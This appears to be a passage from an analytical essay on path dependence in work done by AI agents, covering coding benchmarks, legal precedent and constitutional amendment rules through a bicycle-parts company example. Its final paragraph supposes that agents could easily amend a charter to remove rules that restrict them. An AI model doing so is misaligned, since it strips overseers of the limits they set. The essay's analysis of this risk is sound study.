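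The location of the examples mattered more than their number. Agents writing a new task endpoint adopted the less natural option in 96 percent of runs when the three existing files for tasks used it, but in only 4 percent when the three files for projects used it instead. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the option in 11 of 15 runs after a single example in the right file, but never after two examples in other files.

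When every endpoint used one option but the task description said that the other took precedence, agents followed this written rule in 59 of 60 runs. With a code example instead of the rule, they switched in 38 of 60, and with neither, they never switched. The bicycle-parts company could therefore probably stop format A from spreading by adding one sentence to its instructions. In the model, the revision cost would then stop growing. But the rule wouldn't change the scripts that already use A, and the company would have to run both formats until somebody converted them.

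OpenAI saw similar copying on a much larger scale. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), written by an OpenAI employee, describes an internal product whose code came entirely from Codex, the company's coding agent. The work began in late August 2025 with GPT-5, and five months later the product had about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged changes. Three engineers, later seven, directed the agents. Codex copied patterns it found in the code, including poor ones. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up, until there was too much to clean. They then wrote their preferences as rules and set agents to look regularly for violations and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute.

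This is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't measure how many bad patterns remained. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know how such a codebase will hold up over years. The team estimates that building the product took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. If dependents accumulate in proportion, the project fits the "building is ten times faster" row of the table, and the recurring repairs are an attempt to move it to the last row.

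### What happens when agents extend their own code

Copying an early choice makes it more common but doesn't necessarily make it harder to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents have to keep working with their own early designs. It has 36 programming problems, divided into a total of 196 stages called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its code from the previous one, but no record of its earlier reasoning. The specification describes only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the internal design. The agent never sees the tests.

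In one problem, agents build a tool that searches code. At first the tool only needs to find text in Python files. Later checkpoints add more languages and searches by grammatical structure, so an agent that built everything around text patterns has to rewrite most of its program.

The researchers tested 15 models in the first half of 2026, and none solved a whole problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8 percent of checkpoints.

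To measure how the code itself changed, they gave each function a mass of

C × √S,

where C is the number of independent paths through the function and S is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 12 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 120. Ten functions with 3 paths and 16 lines each also have a combined mass of 120, so a program made up of these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a known wasteful pattern.

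Erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 by adding a nearly identical branch for each new option. Orlanski and colleagues found that erosion rose in 53 percent of the 473 open-source Python projects whose histories they examined. On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded as the code in those projects, at 0.68 against 0.34. A checkpoint may involve far more or less work than a step in a project's history, so it is hard to say how much faster the agents' code got worse.

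A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints where it passed every test fell from 14.8 to 9.2 percent, and its code still got worse as each problem went on. Newer models have improved only a little. According to the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra passed every test at 16.3 percent of checkpoints, Claude Opus 5.5 at 14.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 at 13.3 percent. GPT-6 Astra's code was half as verbose as GPT-5.5's but slightly more eroded.

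The rising cost per checkpoint doesn't prove that early decisions caused the increase, because the programs also grew and the later tasks may have been harder. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of earlier work more directly, using 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from their own earlier work. Five coding systems, each run with both GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

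Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. When the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, agents succeeded 33.6 percent of the time from the developers' code and 19.6 percent from their own.

The agents' disadvantage when building on their own code came from existing errors rather than general untidiness. In 68 percent of the pairs, the agent's own code already failed tests for earlier changes when the new task began. Agents couldn't see those tests, and they almost never repaired the failures. When their code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared, and agents succeeded 56.6 percent of the time from their own code and 54.3 percent from the developers'. An earlier change did not cause more trouble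 when more of the program depended on the code it touched.

This is good evidence that agents' code is not always hard to build on. It is weaker evidence about decisions like format A, because the sequences are only three changes long and the typical change affects 17 lines. More importantly, format A passes every test because the agents who wrote the company's tests also assumed it.

### Do late fixes really cost more?

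The idea that mistakes become more expensive to fix with delay predates AI agents. Its best-known evidence is a curve in Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), based on data from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. The curve rises about a hundredfold before delivery for large projects and less steeply for small ones. One table that draws on Boehm's figures puts the cost of fixing a mistake in a program's requirements at 1 unit if the team finds it immediately, 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing.

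*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced later versions of the claim and found that nearly all led back to Boehm. One report on NASA projects listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book used real project data. Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers logged their time by the minute.

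Requirements mistakes took a median of 13 minutes to fix when found at the first review, 10 minutes when found in component tests, and 24 minutes when found in system tests. Most such differences between stages were too small or too uncertain to count. The exception was planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes to fix at the requirements review and 24 minutes during component tests. Repair times varied so widely that the study could have missed a doubling, though it would have detected a fiftyfold increase.

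All 171 projects used the same management method, which aims to catch mistakes early. Half lasted 61 days or less, and the data stop at delivery, before outside users come to depend on a program. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may still exist in very large or complex systems. They mention engineers from Toshiba and IBM who reported that fixes after delivery of large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones, though nobody can check the underlying data. By contrast, on a million-line missile defence system, changes to the design took only about twice as much effort as changes to code and tests.

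These findings are easier to reconcile if dependents, rather than time alone, make a decision harder to change. A quarter of the fixes in the 171 projects were to documentation, and a misspelt comment is as easy to correct after a year as after a day. For such a mistake k is zero, so with the other figures unchanged, a correction in the model is worth making until day 360. The customer format is harder to change because other scripts depend on it. The minutes and ratios come from human teams and may not apply to AI agents, but a script written for format A needs repair when the format changes, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

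### How far cheap rewriting can help

If agents can write code with little enough effort, an organization might replace its dependents instead of repairing them. Lopopolo argues that when agents work much faster than people can review, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". OpenAI's team sometimes had Codex write its own version of part of an outside library because this took less effort than working around the original. Snorkel AI says that even minor changes often require a complete rewrite, because agent-written code is easier to rewrite than to extend, but it gives no measurement of how often this happens.

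In SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5 cost $1.51 per checkpoint on average, or about $8 to write a program and take it through all its later versions. A company could easily afford to start again at that price, but GPT-5.5 failed at least one test on every problem. A replacement that loses some of the old program's functions may do more harm than the mistake it was meant to correct. OpenAI's account describes many small corrections but no replacement of a decision that the whole product depended on.

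An organization can also rewrite every part of a system without changing the decision behind it. More than half of the world's railway routes use a track gauge that George Stephenson carried over from coal tramways. Puffert points out that none of the original equipment that used it is still in service. Railways almost never replaced everything at once, so each new part had to fit the old track or wheels still in use. In the same way, the bicycle-parts company could rewrite each of its scripts ten times and still keep format A, because each new script has to work with the others. The railways are only an analogy, and agents have an advantage over them because they can replace every script in one night.

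Agents can't repair dependents outside the company. An accountant may import a monthly file that identifies customers by email address, and a delivery firm may use the same addresses to match parcels to orders. Each would have to change its own system, at a time that suits everyone. Puffert notes that railways, too, hesitate to change their gauge unless neighbouring lines do the same, so they have to coordinate the change as well as pay for new track. If outside dependents account for $100 of the $400 that each day adds to the revision cost, a switch made after 180 days would cost more than it was worth, even if agents could repair everything inside the company for free.

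Old data and contracts also limit what a company can change. If a couple share an email address and their orders don't show who bought what, no new program can separate their records. And if the company has promised a two-year warranty to whoever holds a particular email address, it has to honour that promise whatever format its records use.

### Keeping dependents behind a boundary

An organization can also reduce the number of dependents it will have to repair by using a modular design, in which the parts of a system interact only through agreed interfaces and don't rely on each other's internal choices. The bicycle-parts company could write one function that takes an order and returns the customer's record. Billing, returns and the newsletter would all call this function, and only its code would depend on how the company identifies customers. To switch to B, agents would change the function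 and convert the records, however many scripts called the function.

In practice, some scripts would bypass the function. If one in ten did, k would fall from 400 to 40, which has the same effect as making repairs ten times cheaper. Suppose the company discovers on day 180 that A was a mistake. Without the function, switching would cost $72,500 and avoid only $18,500 in further losses, so the company would stay with A. With the function, switching would cost $7,700 and leave the company $10,800 better off. If the chance of such a discovery is one in ten, the function is worth building for less than $1,080.

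One of Pan and colleagues' cases shows the benefit of making a change in a single place. The task was to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer defines some names the code used. The human developer defined the missing names once for the whole file. Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, replaced them only in the function that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. But later code relied on the shared definitions, and the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests at the third task.

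OpenAI's team set such boundaries early. It divided the code for each business area into fixed layers that can depend on each other in only one direction, and automatic checks reject any code that breaks this rule. Lopopolo says companies usually postpone this kind of structure until they have hundreds of engineers, but agents need it from the start. This fits the model, in which faster building leaves less time to correct a mistake, though OpenAI didn't build a second version without the layers for comparison. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes a related system, EvoX Genesis, in which agents build software over more than a thousand short episodes. Each episode inherits versioned agreements about the directories it works in, and the system can run some of its interface agreements as tests. These are case studies too, so they show that agents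 can work this way for a long time, but not how much effort it saves when correcting mistakes.

Boundaries between modules may also slow the copying of bad patterns. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, agents rarely copied from the files for a different resource, even when they had read them. Good patterns don't spread well across such a boundary either, so a company that corrects one module would have to give a written rule to the agents working on the others.

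An interface can become hard to change. If the company's function took an email address as its input instead of an order, every script that called it would still assume format A, and switching to B would mean repairing every script. Menzies and colleagues give a larger example from military procurement, where teams can revise the software for an aircraft carrier's lifts or radar displays fairly freely if the interfaces are well defined, but a bad early decision about the ship itself may be too expensive to reverse. The agent that chose format A only needed to recognise that the company might one day want to identify customers differently, and to keep the choice of identifier out of the interface. It could have done this without predicting that customers would change their email addresses.

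## How precedent becomes entrenched

A good interface limits how much code depends on a decision. But a decision can also persist because agents treat it as a reason to decide the same way again, which makes it a precedent. Suppose a customer of the bicycle-parts company asks for a free replacement for a chain that snapped after four months. The company has no rule for this, so an agent uses its own judgement, sends a new chain and records the ruling. The next agent that gets a complaint about a chain searches the old rulings first.

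Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States have worked like this for centuries. The history of those courts is only an analogy for AI agents, because human judges have careers, politics and colleagues. Formal models of precedent assume only a decision-maker, an earlier decision, and some disadvantage to departing from it, so they also apply to agents wherever those conditions hold.

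### Why an old ruling gains force

Following a precedent saves effort. According to *Overruling and the instability of law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007), judges who change a precedent have to do more fact-finding and writing, persuade their colleagues and risk criticism. An agent also does less work by copying an old ruling than by working out how long a chain ought to last.

Other people then start to rely on the ruling. The company sets money aside for replacements and describes its practice on its website, both of which now depend on the ruling. *Path Dependence and Legal Development* makes the same point about law, where the room to change a rule depends on how many other parts of the law rest on it.

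The need for consistency makes a ruling harder to reverse even if nobody has relied on it yet. Chen and Eraslan (2020) observe in *Learning While Setting Precedents* that treating similar cases differently often harms an organization, because it looks unfair and damages public confidence.

Finally, people may stop bringing challenges. In one version of Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, two parties to a dispute go to an appeals court only if

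(p_O − p_P)D > 2X,

where D is the amount at stake, X is what each side would spend on the case, and p_O and p_P are the challenger's and the defender's estimates of the chance that the court will overturn the precedent. If $10,000 is at stake and the estimates are 60 and 50 percent, the left side is $1,000, so the parties settle unless the case would cost each of them less than $500. If every dispute ends this way, the first precedent lasts forever. Whether the precedent is any good doesn't enter into the condition.

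Precedent may also make the need for a challenge harder to notice. *The Path Dependence of the Law* argues that judges who can point to a precedent have less need to justify their decisions, and so are less likely to notice that conditions have changed. A customer who reads on the company's website that the company doesn't replace nine-month-old chains may never complain, and then no agent sees the case.

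### Why the order of cases matters

In *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway argued that common law is path-dependent by design because courts follow *stare decisis*, the principle that they should stand by earlier rulings. Hathaway used theories of increasing returns, biological evolution, and the sequencing of choices to argue that early rulings can lock in, that chances for major change are brief and rare, and that the order in which cases reach the courts can shape the law.

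The order in which cases arrive can matter. Suppose the company has replaced a chain that broke after 4 months and refused to replace one that broke after 12, and each new agent copies the ruling on the most similar case. Two more customers then write in, one whose chain broke after 7 months and one whose chain broke after 9.

If the 7-month case comes first, the closest ruling is the replacement at 4 months, so the agent replaces the chain. The 9-month case is then closer to 7 than to 12, so the agent replaces that chain too. If the 9-month case comes first, the closest ruling is the refusal at 12 months, so the agent refuses. The 7-month case is then closer to 9 than to 4, so the agent refuses again. Both outcomes depend on which customer wrote first, even though every agent followed the same sensible method.

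*Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (Callander and Clark, 2017) shows that reasoning by analogy can be a lower court's best option when it doesn't know which legal outcome the facts of a case call for. In the paper's model, a higher court chooses cases to clarify the law, based on what earlier cases revealed, and the law can become more complicated but never simpler. Suppose the company has replaced chains at 2 and 6 months, so agents replace everything in between. If a close look at a 4-month case confirms this, nothing changes. If it shows that the company should refuse, agents must remember an exception with a boundary on each side. No single later case can remove those boundaries, because the model has no way to withdraw a precedent.

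### When judges can overrule

A court that dislikes a precedent can distinguish it, which means accepting the precedent but deciding that it doesn't cover the new case. The court can also overrule the precedent and replace it with a new rule. Suppose the company has refused to replace a bicycle chain because it was nine months old. An agent could distinguish that ruling by limiting it to ordinary bicycles and replacing a nine-month-old chain from a cargo bike. Or it could overrule the ruling by deciding that nine months is no longer too old.

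Gennaioli and Shleifer's model of overruling is about dog bites. Dogs range in aggressiveness from 0 to 1, and the first judge sets a threshold A above which owners are liable. A low threshold leads owners to leash peaceful dogs, and a high one lets dangerous dogs run free. Judges dislike both results but weigh them differently, so each judge j has a favourite threshold, A_j. Compared with that favourite, a rule at A costs the judge

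½(A − A_j)².

Changing the rule takes a fixed amount of effort, k, however large the change. A judge therefore overrules when

(A − A_j)² ≥ 2k.

With k = 0.02, judges overrule any rule that is at least 0.2 from their favourite. Suppose the best threshold for society is 0.5, and that some judges favour victims, some favour owners and some are unbiased. The outcome depends on how far apart they are:

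| Favourite thresholds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 | Nobody overrules anybody, so the first ruling lasts forever |
| 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65 | The two biased groups keep overruling each other, unless an unbiased judge rules first |
| 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 | Every group overrules the others, and the law never settles |

Overruling doesn't improve the law on average in any of these cases. The distance between two judges is the same in both directions, so if an unbiased judge would overrule a biased one, the biased judge would also overrule the unbiased one. Gennaioli and Shleifer find an exception when unbiased judges need less effort to change a rule. If k were halved for them alone in the second row, they would replace thresholds of 0.35 and 0.65 with 0.50, and the biased judges would not change it back.

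If larger changes also take more effort, judges move the rule only part of the way towards the one they prefer. The law then fluctuates less, but the first precedent is more likely to become permanent. Gennaioli and Shleifer think distinguishing works better than overruling. In a companion model, distinguishing improves the law on average because it responds to the facts of new cases, whereas overruling replaces one blunt rule with another.

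Agents that all run on one AI model probably resemble the case in the first row. They may disagree so little that none finds an old ruling worth changing, even if changing it takes almost no effort. An organization that mixes AI models with different leanings might see more overruling, but the theoretical model gives no reason to expect better rules unless the agents with better judgement can also change rules more easily.

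### Learning while bound by earlier rulings

Chen and Eraslan study a decision-maker who, unlike the judges in the dog-bite model, has to find out which rulings to prefer. Each case has a value x between 0 and 1, and the right answer is yes if x is at most an unknown threshold θ. Before ruling, the decision-maker can pay a fixed amount to investigate and learn θ exactly.

Under binding precedent, the decision-maker must approve any case at or below the highest one it has approved, and refuse any case at or above the lowest one it has refused. This holds even after an investigation shows that an earlier ruling was wrong, whereas under nonbinding precedent the decision-maker can correct the mistake. Chen and Eraslan prove that a decision-maker bound by precedent investigates more at first than an unbound one, because an early mistake would last. Later it investigates less, because it may not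 be free to use what it learns.

Made-up figures for the simplest version of their model show both effects. Suppose chains break after either 6 or 12 months, equally often, and that the company should replace any chain that breaks before a fair lifetime. That lifetime is 3, 9 or 15 months with equal probability, and a laboratory test would reveal which. Without the test, the company's best guess is to replace at 6 months and refuse at 12, and each guess has a one in three chance of being wrong. Wrongly replacing a chain costs $30, and wrongly refusing costs $60 in lost business. The company gives each case 90 percent as much weight as the one before. The expected total cost of its mistakes is then:

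| Cost of the test | Nonbinding precedent | Binding precedent |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | $0 | $0 |
| $120 | $9 | $0 |
| $150 | $9 | $73 |
| $160 | $150 | $150 |

When the test costs $120, a company that can change its mind replaces 6-month chains on a guess and tests only when a 12-month chain arrives. A company that must follow its precedents tests the first chain, whatever its age. When the test costs $150, the company bound by precedent no longer tests if the first chain is 6 months old. It replaces that chain on a guess and must then replace every later 6-month chain. A test could then improve only its rulings on 12-month chains. That would be worth $110, less than the test costs, so the company never runs one.

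Binding precedent therefore does better when the burden of investigating is small compared with what is at stake, as Chen and Eraslan prove for this version of the model. Their comparison counts only the harm that mistakes do to society. The decision-maker, who also bears the burden of investigating, would always prefer not to be bound by precedent.

Binding precedent prompts extra investigation only if the decision-maker cares about later cases. An agent whose whole task is to close one complaint cares only about that complaint, so binding precedent preserves its mistakes without making it investigate further. Telling it that its ruling will bind later agents might make it more careful, but only if it gives weight to their cases.

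Courts can also follow each other without any duty to do so. *Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) models appeals courts that see each other's rulings and each have some private information about how a supreme court would read the law. Later courts rely more on the earlier rulings and less on their own information, as in a cascade. The US Supreme Court often takes a case because lower courts disagree, so it is less likely to review a wrong answer that they agree on.

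### What happened in American courts

*The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) tested whether judge-made law settles down over time, using 461 state appeals court decisions from 1970 to 2005 on the economic loss rule in construction disputes. Under this rule, a homeowner whose builder fitted the windows badly can't sue for negligence to recover the cost of refitting them, although a claim for breach of contract may succeed. If rain gets in and ruins the furniture, the homeowner can sue for negligence.

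Courts applied the rule without exception in about 63 percent of cases. In 25 percent they made an exception that most states accept, and in 12 percent they made one that other courts had rejected. Exceptions became rarer until the early 1990s and then more common again. Niblett and colleagues say that if they had done the study a decade earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged. New legal ideas don't explain the later rise in disputed exceptions, because courts were adopting exceptions that courts elsewhere had already considered and rejected.

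States also differed widely. New York courts made exceptions in 16 percent of cases and California courts in 53 percent. Builders in Colorado owe homeowners a duty that builders in neighbouring Utah don't. Niblett and colleagues couldn't explain the variation by region, economic growth, how states choose their judges or the judges' politics. Path dependence is a plausible explanation, since each state's courts follow their own precedents, but nobody can test this by rerunning a state's history. Over the period, California courts made fewer exceptions and Florida courts made more, so early precedents didn't fix the law permanently.

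The US Supreme Court rarely overrules its precedents outright. The political scientist David Schultz counted 145 reversals of constitutional precedents between 1789 and 2020, when the Court issued more than 25,000 decisions. This doesn't show how well precedents withstand challenges, because nobody challenges most of them, and a court can also weaken a precedent by distinguishing it repeatedly. Political scientists whose work Gennaioli and Shleifer review found that the Court tends to overrule precedents that conflict with its political orientation, and that justices who voted against a new rule don't change their votes once it is established. Below the Supreme Court, a ruling can be short-lived. A 1995 Florida decision that used the economic loss rule to block misrepresentation claims lasted a year.

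Precedents also lose authority as they age. *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (Black and Spriggs, 2013) found that courts cite a typical Supreme Court decision less as it gets older. Niblett and colleagues tracked one example, *East River*, a 1986 shipping case in which the Supreme Court endorsed the economic loss rule. The decision didn't bind state courts, but afterward they denied the plaintiff recovery in 76 percent of the cases that cited it, compared with 63 percent of those that didn't. The share of cases citing it has fallen since the early 1990s.

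Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, though. An old ruling still has an effect when judges cite a newer case that relied on it. Judges may also cite a prestigious ruling to support a conclusion they reached for other reasons, as Niblett and colleagues suspect some did with *East River*. An AI organization's rulings needn't fall out of use as they age, because a search that ranks records only by similarity returns a five-year-old ruling as readily as yesterday's.

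### The case for following precedent

In 1932, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that it usually matters more for a rule of law to be settled than for it to be settled right. The argument applies equally to a company. Several different cutoffs for replacing chains might be reasonable, but customers can plan only if they know which one applies. Gennaioli and Shleifer, who are skeptical of judge-made law, accept that a bad but stable rule may be better than unpredictable rules that are just as bad on average.

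Precedent also protects people from arbitrary differences in treatment. If two customers send in identical chains in the same week and only one gets a replacement, the other has a fair complaint, even if the company could defend each ruling on its own. Having to follow earlier rulings makes it harder for an agent to favour a customer who writes more politely or complains more loudly.

Old rulings also store knowledge. *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* (Capps, 2026) builds on Bayesian updating, the standard method for revising a belief given new evidence. Suppose five agents investigate a question independently, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, and all reach the same conclusion. A sixth agent that started out undecided should then be nearly 99 percent sure of that conclusion. Starting again from nothing would waste the earlier work and put too much trust in its own judgment.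 If the other four merely copied the first, as in a cascade, the sixth agent should be only 70 percent sure.

AI agents may need precedent more than human judges do. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that language models' interpretations of legal texts changed with the format of the question. Coan and Surden (2025) point out that legal analysis from such models seems neutral and objective, which makes such problems easy to overlook. Without precedent, the same complaint about the same chain could get different answers depending on how the software words the prompt.

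Brandeis made an exception for constitutional cases because a legislature can hardly correct the court's mistakes in them. The same reasoning suggests that an organization can safely follow strict precedent if someone outside it can easily change its rules. The owners of the bicycle-parts company look at the accounts only once a quarter, so its agents have more reason to keep their own rulings open to correction.

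### A language model as an appeals judge

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested how strongly precedent affects a language model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that researchers had given to 31 US federal judges in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent or didn't.

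Posner and Saran found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. In the original experiment with human judges, by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, sympathy influenced decisions and precedent had no detectable effect, though with so few judges the experiment could have missed a moderate one. Posner and Saran also tried prompts meant to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges, without success.

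They later tested GPT-5 on a different case, in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). The question was which state's law governed a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, whereas federal judges had done so only about half the time. That experiment measured how well the model applied a legal rule, which is easier to score than how far a precedent should reach. Posner still thinks models are unlikely to replace human judges soon, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

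Sympathy is one of the things that leads judges to make exceptions to the law. Niblett and colleagues found that courts made disputed exceptions in 18 percent of cases with a weak plaintiff and a strong defendant, compared with 7 percent when both sides were strong. Some of those exceptions were probably mistakes, and a judge who follows the law whatever the defendant is like has an obvious appeal. But a decision-maker that never feels sympathy has one less reason to ask whether the rule is wrong.

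### Following a ruling or following its grounds

The precedent that Posner and Saran used came from outside the model, whereas agents at the bicycle-parts company retrieve rulings that other agents on the same model wrote. The company's agents also have no opponent looking for flaws in those rulings. In court, the losing side can pay a lawyer to do this, but a customer who gets a refusal by email may not know that an earlier ruling exists. Agents may follow these rulings without being told to, because of the experience-following that Xiong and colleagues observed.

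The harm from following precedent depends on whether an agent copies an earlier decision or applies the reasoning behind it. For example, an early entry might read, "Replaced a chain that broke after seven months, because the supplier had reported a faulty batch." An agent that copies the decision will replace any chain that breaks within seven months, while one that applies the reasoning will replace chains from that batch and decide other cases on their own facts. Lawyers similarly distinguish the result of a case from its *ratio decidendi*, the reasoning behind the result.

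The two approaches lead to different actions when the grounds for a ruling turn out to be false. If the supplier finds that its report was wrong and the batch was sound, an agent that follows the grounds no longer has a reason to replace the chains, but one that follows the ruling keeps replacing them. Each replacement then adds another precedent. The agents in the AI Village acted much like the second agent when they let their vote against Claude Code stand.

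Following the stated grounds for a decision is also risky, because they may not be the reasons that produced it. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment wrote about precedent and policy and didn't mention the defendant's character, although it had influenced their decisions. A language model's explanation can also leave out something that influenced its decision. Broad grounds can also spread a mistake further than the ruling alone would. If the first agent had written "because the customer was not at fault", later agents could cite that to justify replacing almost any part the company sells.

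The company could test which approach its agents take by showing them the seven-month ruling and a complaint about a six-month-old chain from a different batch. If they replace the chain more often than agents that haven't seen the ruling, they are giving weight to the result beyond its stated grounds. Wording the record as a rule, such as "replace chains from this batch while the supplier's report stands," might work better than only describing what an agent did, because the coding agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiments nearly always put a written rule ahead of the examples around it.

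## What hard-to-amend constitutions do to error correction

Agents tend to follow a written rule over the examples around it, so a mistake in the rule can do more harm than a mistake in one old ruling. Suppose the agents at the bicycle-parts company end their arguments about chains by writing a charter. Its first article promises a free replacement for any chain that breaks within five months. Its last article is an amendment rule, a procedure for changing an organization's highest rules.

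Countries have tried different amendment rules for more than two centuries, and political scientists have measured the results. Their findings about governments apply to AI agents only by analogy, but the arithmetic of voting applies directly to any group that votes.

### Why founders bind their successors

Founders can make a constitution hard to change by setting a high voting threshold, as Germany does by requiring two-thirds of both chambers of its legislature. They can also require several bodies to agree. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of Congress and ratification by three-quarters of the states. Greece imposes delays by requiring two successive parliaments to approve a revision, with an election in between, and five years to pass before the next revision. Many constitutions also prohibit amending some clauses, such as those on human rights or the form of government.

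Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, explains that constitutions are made hard to amend so that people know their rights and the rules of political competition in advance. A majority that can rewrite the rules at will may do so whenever it expects to lose. France sets its electoral system by ordinary legislation, and it switched to proportional representation in 1985 and back again in 1986. In Greece, a new electoral law applies to the next election only if two-thirds of parliament supports it, and otherwise to the one after that, so a narrow majority can't change the system for the election it is about to fight.

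The bicycle-parts company has similar reasons to bind its agents. Customers buy its chains because of the promise. An agent about to miss a profit target could meet it by shortening the promised five months just before a wave of claims, and a charter that takes time to change removes that temptation. James Madison's preference for a lasting constitution prevailed over Thomas Jefferson's wish for frequent changes, but Jefferson had a point too, because rules that are hard to change protect bad promises as well as good ones.

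### What a higher threshold rules out

Suppose nine agents vote on the charter. Each favours a different replacement period, from 4 to 12 months in one-month steps. An agent votes for a proposed period only if it is closer to the agent's favourite than the current period is.

The present rule is 5 months. A proposal of 8 months wins the votes of the six agents that favour 7 months or more. A proposal of 10 months wins only five votes, because the agent that favours 7 is closer to 5 than to 10. The table shows which whole-month proposals can pass under each threshold, and which rules could not be changed once in force.

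| Votes needed | Changes that can pass from 5 months | Rules that no vote could change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 | 8 |
| 6 of 9 | 6, 7 or 8 | 7 to 9 |
| 7 of 9 | 6 | 6 to 10 |
| 8 of 9 | None | 5 to 11 |
| 9 of 9 | None | 4 to 12 |

If seven votes are needed, the agents can move from 5 months to 6 but no further, although six of the nine still want a longer period. Adding a veto has a similar effect. Suppose five votes are enough but the company's owner must also agree, and the owner prefers 6 months. The owner would reject 7 months because it is no closer to 6 than 5 is, so again only 6 can pass.

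Tsebelis calls the rules in the last column the core, the outcomes that nobody can change given the amendment rule and what the voters want. Tsebelis and Nardi point out in *Long constitutions are not garrulous, they are restrictive* that the core expands as the number of chambers and the required majorities increase.

Thresholds look better if agents disagree about facts rather than preferences. Suppose each of the nine agents independently judges whether a change is good or bad, and is right 70 percent of the time.

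| Votes needed | Good changes that pass | Bad changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 6 of 9 | 73% | 2.5% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.4% |
| 5 of 9 in each of two separate groups | 81% | 1% |

Raising the threshold from five votes to seven stops nearly all the bad changes, but also more than half of the good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often each kind is proposed, and on how much harm comes from passing a bad change or blocking a good one. Requiring approval from a second independent group stops more bad changes and fewer good ones than a threshold of six does, but it takes twice as many voters.

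These figures don't hold for agents that make the same mistakes. If all nine run on one model and always reach the same verdict, 70 percent of good changes and 30 percent of bad ones pass, whatever the threshold. Real agents probably fall between the two cases. A company that wants a supermajority rule to protect it from bad changes would first have to check how often its agents misjudge the same proposals.

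### Whether flexible constitutions last longer

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years. Their 2007 working paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, describes the method. They listed 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006, of which 192 were still in force. They counted a change as an amendment if politicians followed the existing procedure, and as a replacement if they didn't. They used a survival model to estimate how wars, coups, economic conditions and features of the text affected a constitution's risk of ending in any given year.

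How often a constitution has been amended is a poor measure of how easy it is to amend, because the pressures that produce amendments can also bring down constitutions. Elkins and colleagues instead estimated the chance of an amendment in a given year under each procedure, with all other factors held at their average. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of reaching the age of fifty, compared with 13 percent for one that was a standard deviation harder to amend. Constitutions also lasted longer where a court could review whether laws complied with them.

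Norway has the second-oldest written constitution still in use. The Local reports that the country amended it 316 times, in 67 different years, after adopting it in 1814. *Norways Enduring Constitution*, by the Comparative Constitutions Project, concludes that, in general, a constitution too rigid to adjust will force its subjects to replace it.

The 2009 book adds that extremely flexible constitutions also face a higher risk of replacement. Tsebelis doubts this, partly because the risk starts to rise in the middle of the range of flexibility, not at the extreme, and also objects to the inclusion of dictatorships, whose rulers may ignore the constitution. Of the democratic constitutions Tsebelis examined, nine were over a century old. Six of those were easy to amend and three, including the American one, were hard to amend. That fits the main finding, but the list includes only surviving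 constitutions, so it can't show how many flexible ones were replaced early.

A constitution can also last a long time without being good at correcting errors. Elkins and colleagues assume that the main threat to a constitution is a leader who wants more power than it allows. If the constitution is easy to amend, the leader can change it, and if it isn't, the leader may discard it. In the 1990s and early 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments that allowed them to run again. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela faced hostile legislatures and oversaw new constitutions instead. The Brazilian, Argentine and Colombian constitutions survived, but each lost a rule that restrained the president. A charter that agents can easily amend might last for years in the same way, with the agents changing any rule that restricts them.

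### Does the formal rule matter?

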